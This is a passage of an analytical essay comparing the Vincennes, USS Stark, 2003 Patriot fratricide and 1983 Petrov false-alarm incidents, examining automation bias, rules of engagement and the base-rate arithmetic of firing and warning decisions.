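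The tapes give firm evidence for part of this. At 10:22, one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and got data for an A-6 that was 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The track number had therefore moved to another aircraft, and at least one person on the Vincennes had looked at that aircraft's data. Two crew members also remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded 385 knots in the recorded data before it was hit. Expecting an attack might lead people to overestimate a speed, but it doesn't explain why both figures were so close to the A-6's.

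The thesis's statistical analysis is less convincing. Dotterway plotted 18 remembered altitudes against time and found a weak to moderate downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49, where −1 would be a perfectly straight descent. She then removed the altitudes that roughly matched the airliner's real path, along with a few that fitted neither aircraft. The correlation among the rest strengthened to −0.84, and adding the A-6 reading brought it to −0.90. But removing the climbing points would leave a descending line whatever had caused the errors. Some of the remaining points are also the remembered altitudes of about 7,800 feet, which may be those of the falling wreck.

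Timing is also a problem, because the A-6's track dropped out of the system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, by about 10:23:45 at the latest. The investigators placed the first reports to Rogers of a descent just after that. Some crew members remembered a descent starting earlier, at around 20 miles, which would fit the A-6 better. Anyone who called up the track's full readout would also have seen its distance, and 110 miles is hard to confuse with 20.

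Fogarty's team wrote that no track crossover had occurred, but they meant that track number 4131 had never referred to two aircraft at once, which does not rule out the reuse of 4474. Cox presents the track-number explanation as established fact. *The Vincennes Incident*, by Roberts and Dotterway, calls it one possible explanation, which seems closer to the evidence. The tapes confirm that 4474 was reassigned to an A-6 and that an operator looked it up. The evidence that Rogers then received the A-6's figures is mainly his own later account.

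The track-number hypothesis is also compatible with scenario fulfillment. An operator could have retrieved the wrong aircraft's data, and the rest of the crew could have readily accepted it because they expected a fast, descending aircraft.

### How much the altitude error mattered

Rogers had decided that the aircraft was probably hostile before he heard that it was descending. When it was 28 miles away, the crew of the Vincennes told his superior that it was an F-14 and that they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away.

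The senior officers disagreed about the effect of the later reports. Crowe thought altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, and that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile." Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal." Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

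Rogers's behavior at 20 miles gives some support to Crist and Fogarty. The aircraft had been labeled an F-14, it had not answered warnings, and he had permission to shoot, but he waited. He fired after hearing that the aircraft was descending, but by then it was also about ten miles away and he believed he could not safely wait any longer.

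## USS Stark and USS Vincennes compared: failing to fire and firing wrongly

A little over a year before Rogers fired at the airliner, another American officer in the Gulf waited too long. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief was the tactical action officer, who directs a ship's defenses when the captain is elsewhere, on the frigate USS Stark. He had known about an approaching Iraqi aircraft for about an hour when its missiles hit, and the ship never fired a shot.

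Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released after blacking out most of his opinions. Congressional staff ran a shorter inquiry, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987). The staff had to rely on enlisted sailors because the officers under investigation, on their lawyers' advice, made no statements to them. Fire destroyed the Stark's own records, according to *Ataque al USS "Stark"*, an analysis by the Chilean naval officer Covacevich Castex. Sharp's team therefore had no equivalent of the Vincennes tapes and pieced the evening together from testimony and from radio calls that another ship had recorded.

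### What the sensors showed

Most of this chronology comes from Sharp and uses local time. A 1988 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute is the source for the distance of the first launch and for the radar lock-ons, in which the aircraft's radar stops scanning and follows one target.

| Time | What the sensors, lookouts or other ships picked up | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | Iraqi aircraft heading south over the Gulf | The captain, Glenn Brindel, told Moncrief to watch it closely |
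| 20:58 | Aircraft on the Stark's own radar, 70 miles away | Brindel had just gone to his cabin |
| 21:02 | Aircraft due to pass within four miles; first lock-on | An operator prepared to record data for a routine report |
| 21:03 | Aircraft 43 miles away | The operator asked to send a radio warning; Moncrief said, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Aircraft turned toward the ship, 32.5 miles away | Nobody noticed |
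| 21:07 | First missile launched from 22.5 miles; bright light on the horizon | The lookout reported a surface contact; Moncrief saw the turn, sent for Brindel and ordered a warning |
| 21:08 | Second missile launched; second lock-on | The crew sent two radio warnings |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | The ship's fire-control radar locked on to the aircraft just before the first hit |

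The Stark's crew had enough data. An operator tracked the aircraft continuously on radar from 21:01, even though the automatic detection and tracking equipment was out of order. The destroyer USS Coontz was also reporting by radio that the aircraft was flying a "ship attack profile," the pattern Iraqi pilots used against shipping.

The Stark had anti-aircraft missiles, a 76-millimeter gun, a Phalanx and launchers for chaff, a cloud of material that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx stayed in standby. Its operator had left for the toilet at about 20:50, and nobody was working at the weapons control console. When Moncrief sent an officer there at 21:07, the ship's second in command was sitting in the chair, having come in to discuss administrative business. A sailor armed the chaff launchers only seconds before the first missile hit. The ship also held one course, so the missiles arrived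 near the edge of the arc that the Phalanx could cover, and it might not have stopped them even in automatic mode.

Brindel said publicly that the Phalanx had been in manual mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The newspaper's sources said the Phalanx's radar should still have sounded an alarm in that mode. Sharp found that the gun was in standby, which contradicts Brindel and might explain why nobody heard an alarm.

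### The silenced alarm

The ship also had a missile alarm on its SLQ-32, a receiver that compares radar signals with a stored library and warns its operator if one seems to come from a missile. The U.S. Naval Institute article reports that the main operator had turned off the audible warning. He later said it went off too easily and distracted him from analyzing other signals.

Covacevich Castex quotes an unnamed US Navy official who was almost certain that the crew got no warning because the sound was off and the operator had looked away from the visual signal. A congressional report he cites suggests that having to report aloud to Moncrief may have distracted the operator. Covacevich Castex also writes that the operator switched on his loudspeakers when the aircraft began its approach, though this may refer to the sound of the incoming radar signal and not the missile alarm. The public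 text of Sharp's investigation does not mention the alarm, so the account depends mainly on the operator's reported explanation, which is plausible.

It is much less certain that the alarm would have sounded. Neither of the two SLQ-32 operators saw a missile warning on the screen. The manufacturer said that the library permanently held only Soviet threats, so crews had to load the data for Western missiles such as the Exocet, which Iraq used. Brindel insisted that the Exocet data were loaded, but they may have been wrong or out of date. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, still called the SLQ-32's abilities doubtful after the Navy had spent more than $300 million on design changes.

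### Waiting for an alert or expecting no attack

An operator who turns off an alarm because it sounds too often does not trust it too much, although the silenced alarm suggests an error of omission, with the crew waiting for an alert that never came. The alarm also had no missile to detect before 21:07. By then, Moncrief had put off the radio warning and the crew had missed the turn, although the radar showed it and the SLQ-32 had picked up the first lock-on.

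The Stark's crew may have relied too much on the wider surveillance network. The U.S. Naval Institute article describes newcomers to the Gulf adopting the veterans' view that American radar planes and data links covered the whole air picture. Sailors who think others are watching may become complacent and watch less carefully. But the network did provide an accurate warning, which the Coontz was passing on.

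Expectation explains more of the Stark's failure to fire. Sharp found that Moncrief and the others on watch assumed the aircraft would fly past harmlessly. Iraq had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. American radar-plane crews called Iraqi aircraft "strike support general" instead of "hostile."

The Stark's crew had reason to consider that they might be attacked by mistake. Briefers had told the ship's officers that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger, and a message to the ship repeated this shortly before 17 May. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Stark (FFG-31)*, the pilot apparently believed he was attacking a tanker.

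There is less evidence of scenario fulfillment on the Stark. The lookout who mistook a missile launch for a surface contact may have seen what he expected, but a light on the horizon at night is ambiguous. People in the combat information center missed the aircraft's turn toward the ship, but nobody is known to have reported that it was flying away, which would have been equivalent to the false reports on the Vincennes that the airliner was descending.

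The Stark's crew failed to act against an attacker, while the Vincennes's crew fired on a harmless aircraft. These can fairly be called errors of omission and commission, but the labels do not show that automation bias caused either one, because the main radar data were correct on both ships.

### What changed between the incidents

The Stark's crew already had the authority to defend the ship. Under their rules of engagement, the United States did not intend "to absorb a first attack," and Sharp judged the rules sufficient. Within days of the attack on the ship, the Navy told its ships in the Gulf to defend themselves more aggressively if they believed an attack was imminent, according to The Press' *Frigate's weapons turned off?* (1987).

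In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report on the Vincennes, Crowe wrote that the Stark incident led to a revision of the rules of engagement, which clarified captains' authority to act on signs of hostile intent. Commanders stressed to captains that they "do not have to be shot at before responding." In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice to pilots, warning that ignoring a ship's request for identification could put their aircraft at risk. The emphasis of the rules seems to have changed more than the basic right to fire first.

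Captains could also see what had happened to the Stark's officers. The Navy relieved Brindel, Moncrief and the second in command of their posts in June 1987, and a review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. Admiral Frank Kelso, commander of the Atlantic Fleet, gave them letters of reprimand instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. He cited their heroism in saving the ship and the unlikely source of the attack. Brindel retired at a lower rank, losing about $100,000 in expected retirement pay, and Moncrief resigned without a pension.

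After the Vincennes shootdown, by contrast, Crowe found no culpable conduct on board, and the secretary of defense had the only administrative censure withdrawn. Before the shootdown, Rogers could have known how the Navy had treated officers who failed to fire, but not that it would be so lenient toward a crew that fired wrongly.

### Whether the first error made the second more likely

The documents show that the Stark attack led to changes in the rules of engagement and in what commanders told arriving crews. These changes may have made Rogers readier to fire, but that is an inference.

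Brindel himself said in a July 1988 interview, reprinted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), that the Stark incident had probably contributed to Rogers's decision. He was guessing about another captain's reasoning, and he had an interest in blaming policy for what had happened on his own ship.

He also said that in about 1985 an American warship nearly shot down an Iranian 747 carrying pilgrims after a radar plane passed on false information. Senior officials then urged captains in the Gulf to show extreme restraint, and he gave this as his reason for not shooting at the Iraqi aircraft. If he was right, the Navy overcorrected twice, first toward restraint and then toward firing. Navy officials could not immediately confirm the 1985 incident.

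The best evidence against a strong effect comes from the USS Sides, whose captain, Carlson, judged the aircraft no threat under the same revised rules and with nearly the same data as Rogers. Carlson later blamed Rogers's aggressiveness in a U.S. Naval Institute article. A month before the shootdown, the Vincennes had closed in on an Iranian frigate that was lawfully searching a merchant ship. Robert Hattan, then captain of the Sides, recalled protesting when Rogers ordered him to fall in behind the Iranians, and headquarters told the Vincennes to back off. In his memoir, Rogers presents himself as the cautious one. Carlson had become an open critic of Rogers by the time he gave his account, but Hattan's recollection supports it.

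Iraq had been close to an ally in 1987, whereas Iran had fought American ships in April 1988, so the captain of the Vincennes would have had reason to fire sooner even without the Stark attack. That attack probably made a wrongful shot somewhat more likely, but two incidents are too few to estimate by how much.

### A threshold for firing

A rule from decision theory separates how likely an attack seems from how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that an aircraft is attacking, C_F the cost of firing wrongly and C_M the cost of failing to fire at an attacker. Firing is a mistake only if the aircraft is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F. Holding fire is a mistake only if the aircraft is attacking, so its expected cost is *p* × C_M. Firing has the lower expected cost when:

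*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the captain should fire when the probability that an aircraft is hostile exceeds 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If failing to fire is nine times worse, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and the captain should fire at some aircraft that are probably harmless. Punishing captains who fail to fire can therefore make them more willing to shoot, even if they judge the probability of a threat to be the same as before.

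Suppose 100 aircraft approach a ship and 20 of them are attackers. The crew can sort them only roughly using its displays. Ten aircraft seem 80 percent likely to attack, and eight of them do. Thirty seem 30 percent likely, and nine do. The other 60 seem 5 percent likely, and three do. With better displays, the crew could pick out 20 aircraft, 19 of them attackers, leaving one attacker among the other 80.

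| Displays | Firing threshold | Harmless aircraft fired on | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 2 | 12 |
| Original | 0.1 | 23 | 3 |
| Better | 0.5 or 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

With the original displays, lowering the threshold means the crew misses nine fewer attackers but fires on 21 more harmless aircraft. Raising it again reverses both changes. The crew can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling attackers from other aircraft.

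The harm from firing wrongly also depends on what the aircraft is. If only deaths count, the 290 on the airliner and the 37 on the Stark put the threshold for firing at an attack probability of 290/327, or about 0.89. If a harmless contact could only be a fighter with a crew of two, the threshold falls to 2/39, or about 0.05. Calling the contact an F-14 therefore made an attack seem more likely and, by ruling out an airliner, made a mistake seem less deadly.

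The same reasoning applies to steps short of firing. After some 330 Iraqi missions without an attack on an American warship, Moncrief could reasonably have initially estimated the chance of one at 1 percent or less. That chance would justify firing a missile only if failing to fire was about 100 times worse than firing wrongly. But a needless radio call does almost no harm, so even a 1 percent chance justified a warning.

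The Coontz had taken such steps three days earlier, when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles. Its crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward the ship, and the crew did not fire.

A radio call can also improve discrimination, because the pilot may answer or turn away. When Moncrief said, "No, wait," the Iraqi pilot was four minutes from launching his first missile, and a warning might have told him that his target was an American warship. It might also have failed, since he did not answer the two calls made after the launch. But silence is weak evidence of an attack, because the crew of Flight 655 did not answer either.

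## What the Patriot inquiries found about trust in automatic operation

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 had about a minute to act, and its screen showed the aircraft as a missile. Moncrief, by contrast, had known for about an hour about the aircraft that attacked the Stark, and his radar showed it correctly.

Patriot's job in that war was to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense. But a battery could fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot cannot work with its radar off, so its crews had good reason to fear these missiles.

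### The Tornado

The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

Patriot's computer compares each track with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based the criteria on the many types of these missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

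The Patriot crew had few ways to check the computer's classification of the Tornado as a missile. The IFF query got no reply because the Tornado's transponder had failed, probably through a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send the encrypted Mode IV query but had not loaded the codes for Mode I, which all coalition aircraft were using. A power fault may have disabled both modes, so it is unclear how much the Mode I codes would have helped. The missing reply was also weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the computer had already used it as part of the evidence for a missile.

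The crew could not see the wider air picture either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the only link to battalion headquarters was a radio relay through a neighboring battery.

The RAF Board put the decision time at about one minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, put it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). He does not explain the number, and he may be timing only the last part of the engagement. The Board's figure seems better supported.

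The crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Britain agreed that the crew had followed its rules, but listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

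### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The three accounts of how it happened are not fully consistent.

US Central Command's summary appears in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which also labeled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile too and concluded that it was itself the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the center ordered two missiles launched.

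According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), the screen at the second battery, Echo, showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on Echo's own position. The track looked more credible than the false ones the crew had seen before. A tab on the console would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone could look. Riggs says only that the crew had seconds. He was a television reporter who had traveled with the battalion, but he had left Echo by then and relied on unnamed sources.

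The third account explains why the launch came so quickly. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), after the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers in standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode, apparently because they wanted a second look before anything fired. When the missile track appeared, the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only meant to prepare. But the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so the first available launcher fired.

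The standby rule had made management by exception look like management by consent. No missile could launch until a human ordered the launchers to be made ready, but after that the computer did not need approval for each target.

Hawley also disagrees with Central Command about what the radars detected. He attributes the track to electromagnetic interference rather than a real object. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, detected White's jet nearby. If he is right, the second battery's report was poor confirmation, because the same interference could have produced a false track on both radars. The question may never be settled, since Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

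By the time White died, pilots had become afraid of Patriot. He had written home about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries." The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Lambeth on aircrews who maneuvered violently and made frantic radio calls to get Patriot radars to stop tracking them. On 25 March (the date Bode and Watts give), an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery's radar after receiving a warning that it had targeted him. The Defense Science Board writes that the battery was "believed to be" an enemy one, so the pilot may not have acted out of distrust of Patriot in particular.

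### How the crews learned to trust the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. In his email, he described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Other boards had already examined what the operators did. Vane wanted to know how the air defense branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

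Hawley's explanation begins with Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. That threat seemed to demand automatic operation, and once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, but Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to confuse one object with another. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

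In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode. Scientists later disputed how well the system had performed, but the Army was delighted, and Hawley thinks its self-congratulation turned into complacency. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, writing for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cite Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default.

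Hawley uses the term "undisciplined automation" for cases where designers automate whatever they can and users adopt the result, both without enough thought for how it affects people's performance. The operators get the jobs that are left over. Patriot's developers paid little attention to what those jobs were or whether anyone could do them.

The Army also knew from operational tests that Patriot's computer misclassified some tracks, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and training did not cover it. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested that assumption. Hawley describes the software as "brittle," meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations.

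Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, says in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests found communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. Riggs quotes an internal Army briefing about a battery in Jordan that had false missile tracks before the invasion, which nobody reported to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. While Riggs was in the battalion's command post in Kuwait, a contractor's employee threw open the door and yelled, "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

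Crews also trained by practicing fixed sequences of steps, which the Army's board of inquiry criticized as "rote drills." A crew could perform these perfectly and never learn to question a track. The board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard." The RAF Board similarly complained that training for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had covered generic threats but had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

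The Army then put inexperienced people in key posts in the batteries' control stations and the battalion command centers. It had also reduced crews' experience and training after 1991. Hawley adds in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that routine personnel moves made it hard to keep soldiers in one job long enough to become good at it. FlightGlobal describes the operators who shot down the Tornado as "newly trained," while the RAF Board calls them fully trained. Both could be true, since a soldier can complete every required course and still have little experience.

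The Army also taught its Patriot crews to trust the system. Hawley quotes a description of their culture as one of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." He calls the result "automation misuse," which means relying on automation more than its performance justifies, and says it took the form of automation bias.

### How far to rely on Hawley

Hawley began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and had access to classified reports, but he is also defending a long-held position. He says that he warned the Army against automatic mode in a 1992 paper and that a senior warrant officer on the later inquiry told him the paper had "predicted everything." But the 1992 version was unpublished, and Hawley and colleagues released their version in 2005, after the shootdowns, so readers have to take his word for how specific the original warning was.

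His team's conclusion also matches what Vane believed when he asked for the study, as he had already complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation." The conclusion may still be right, but a team looking for the roots of over-trust was likely to find some.

Hawley criticizes his own profession. He reviewed about 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot and found that they never discussed whether operators could still supervise the system effectively. A Defense Science Board task force reached similar conclusions about trust and operator control. It finished in June 2004, four months before Hawley briefed Vane, so it was not repeating his findings, though both relied on the same military inquiries.

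### Why a very small error rate was enough

The Defense Science Board also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the crews being unusually careless. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights during the 30 days of major combat, and there were about 60 Patriot batteries. The Board says this made the possible observations of friendly aircraft number "in the millions," so even a very low failure rate could produce a shootdown. It does not show its calculation, but if every battery saw every flight once, the total would be 41,000 × 60, or 2.46 million. No battery could see the whole region, so the real number may have been much smaller.

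Suppose, using three invented figures, that each flight passes only five batteries, that the computer labels a friendly aircraft as a missile once in every 10,000 encounters, and that crews catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. That gives 205,000 encounters, and crews would still miss about two mistakes.

false missile labels = 205,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20.5

shootdowns = 20.5 × 0.1 = about 2

If the crews caught 99 mistakes out of 100 instead, the expected number of shootdowns would fall to about 0.2, which still leaves a nearly one-in-five chance of at least one shootdown.

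The same numbers give an estimate of how far a crew should trust a missile symbol. Patriot units engaged nine real ballistic missiles in the war. If five batteries saw each one and labeled it correctly, there would be 45 true missile labels and 20.5 false ones. The computer would correctly label 99.99 percent of friendly aircraft, but nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. With 900 missiles and the same error rate, fewer than one missile label in 200 would be wrong.

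This supports the Board's view that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for the actual war. Hawley's most quoted figure is that 18 percent of the engagements by American Patriot units, two of 11, were fratricides. The Army considered that rate unacceptable, but it depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 2 percent of engagements.

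The arithmetic assumes that errors were spread evenly, but they probably were not. Riggs's sources say that Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once on the day after White's death, and that these were probably friendly aircraft. An average rate does not reveal such clusters. The planners can still be faulted, because they could have estimated the number of flights in advance. The Board wanted better IFF and extra protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

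### Automation bias or following orders

Hawley defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. Both shootdowns fit that definition fairly well, because the crews relied on software that the Army knew to be fallible. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong track. The RAF Board's description of the Patriot crew launching the missile at the Tornado is consistent with this, although Hawley implies that the system was in automatic mode. He would say that the difference hardly matters, since a poorly trained crew that approves whatever the computer recommends makes the system fully automatic in practice.

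The psychologists' definition is stricter, because a person can neglect other evidence only if it exists and there is enough time to find it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a missile symbol, no IFF reply and no view of the wider air picture. Nothing known to have been on their screen contradicted the computer, so this was not an error of commission in the strict sense. They had about a minute and believed the missile was coming for them. They had also been trained to engage early, so waiting would have gone against doctrine.

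The crew might have been able to use the radio relay to ask about friendly aircraft, which could support the bias explanation, but it is unclear whether an answer would have arrived within a minute. The crew also could not have calibrated their trust in the missile symbol if nobody had told them how often it was wrong.

The case for bias is stronger in the F/A-18 shootdown. The battalion had seen false missile tracks for weeks, one of its officers had been writing daily reports about them, and it knew about the Tornado. Its operators had reason to doubt the symbol but still treated agreement between Patriot radars as proof. But if Hawley is right about the order to ready the launchers, the fatal mistake was forgetting or not knowing that the batteries were in automatic mode. The tactical director took the track seriously enough to prepare for it, but he had not decided to shoot.

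Two other decisions suggest that crews questioned the system when they had longer to think. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. When the 15 missiles appeared on Echo's screen the next day, the battery had lost contact with the command center and was free to fire. Its officers did not trust the system and held back. Both crews used the same software and belonged to the same battalion as the people who had shot down White. The reports are anonymous, and Echo's crew had presumably learned from the day before, but these accounts are hard to reconcile with the view that operators believed whatever the computer showed them.

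The operators' adherence to doctrine therefore explains the Tornado shootdown better than operator bias does, while the F/A-18 shootdown probably involved some over-trust along with a badly designed safeguard. Hawley's own evidence supports this. He warns against blaming the crews too much and writes that the operators did what the Army had trained them to do. He also thought an Army board was wrong to recommend reprimanding the tactical director. Bode and Watts go further and argue that the design and use of such systems set operators up to fail.

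The two explanations call for different remedies. If the Patriot crew was biased, a more skeptical crew in the same van might not have fired on the Tornado. If it was following doctrine, another crew that obeyed the same rules would probably have fired too. In that case, the Army needed to tighten the missile criteria, change the rules and give the battery a working link to the rest of the air defense network.

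## False alarms and disbelief in nuclear early warning

Twenty years before the Patriot shootdowns, Stanislav Petrov also faced a screen that showed incoming missiles. Unlike the crew that fired on the Tornado, he knew that his equipment was new and prone to false alarms. He had no weapon to fire, and his job was to judge the alarm and report it.

### The alert of 26 September 1983

Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command center for the Oko satellites. The Soviet military had accepted the system for service only in December 1982, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, a working paper by Podvig (2025), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces. A computer assessed the satellites' data automatically, but operators could also look at the picture from the sensors.

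Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch." The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike." The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest," Petrov recalled in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual picture showed no missiles. Petrov told the early-warning army's command center that the alarm was false.

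The reason Petrov gave most often for doubting the alert was the number of missiles. In a 2004 interview published by the Sun Journal, he said he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds, and he could not see why anyone would start with five. He also thought a sudden attack would be crazy, however bad relations were. The satellite system was new, and false alarms had happened before. A detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real one would have passed them all so cleanly. RFE/RL adds that ground-based radars had not confirmed the launches.

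The signal was probably sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, was almost 32,000 kilometers up and viewing the American missile fields from a very low angle. This angle normally helped because the thick layer of air absorbed reflected sunlight. But that night, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay directly between the satellite and the sun. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the sensors, and several clouds lighting up in turn would explain the separate apparent launches.

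Forden and his co-authors call this a guess, but other evidence supports it. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting, and the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite that observed the same missile fields from a different angle.

### How far the story depends on Petrov

The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, and the press did not report it until the 1990s. Podvig describes documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents as "virtually nonexistent." Russian memoirs and semi-official histories support the basic facts of an alarm and an investigation, although one dates the alarm to July. Accounts of what Petrov thought, and when, come from interviews he gave ten to thirty years later.

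The radar evidence is the most doubtful of Petrov's reasons. Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so the radars would not have seen a real missile until roughly 15 minutes after launch. But Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), which draws on a 1999 interview with him. At that point the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. The BBC article mentions "satellite radar operators" who saw no missiles. These may have been the people watching the satellite picture, whose failure to see any missiles was immediately useful evidence. The lack of radar detections could have reassured him later, and he may have merged the two kinds of evidence when he retold the story.

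Accounts also differ on whether Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. The Arms Control Association and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, both write that he refused to pass it to Moscow. Keating presents him as the person people imagine when they ask for human control of AI. The BBC article contains both versions, first that he decided not to report the launches and then that he called headquarters to report a malfunction. According to Podvig, the system sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, so Petrov could not have hidden it. He told his superiors that the computer was wrong, which also took courage.

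The claim that he prevented a nuclear war assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on a warning alone. Podvig argues that they planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Before that, they would at most have issued a "preliminary command," which makes it technically possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated." He infers what commanders would have done from their procedures, so the lack of documents also limits his argument.

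Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey, and that one of them would have raised the alarm in his place. An episode from the mid-1970s makes this less certain, because it suggests that professional soldiers could also disbelieve a machine. A technical fault automatically sent about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed and that the others recognized the order as a mistake.

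### Why one alarm is weak evidence

Petrov said in 2004 that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and in 2013 he put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. A calculation with invented numbers shows why the odds may have been much lower.

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The satellites detect 99 percent of attacks and raise one false alarm a year. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would on average be one attack, 0.99 true alarms and 274 false ones.

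chance that an alarm is real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 274) = 0.0036, or about 0.4 percent

Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would hardly help, because there would still be 274 false alarms for each true one. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) likewise note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors often produce mostly false warnings when the danger is rare.

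A second sensor helps far more. Suppose the radars have the same record as the satellites, and their false alarms have unrelated causes. The radars would then have a 1 in 17,520 chance of raising a false alarm in any given half hour, and a 99 percent chance of raising an alarm in a real attack. If the radars confirm the satellites' warning within half an hour, the chance of a real attack rises from 0.4 percent to 98 percent. If the radars show nothing by the time missiles should be in view, the chance falls to about 1 in 28,000.

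In a crisis the calculation starts from a higher chance of attack:

| Chance of attack that day | Satellite alarm alone | Radars confirm | Radars silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 98% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | over 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% | over 99.9% | 3.5% |

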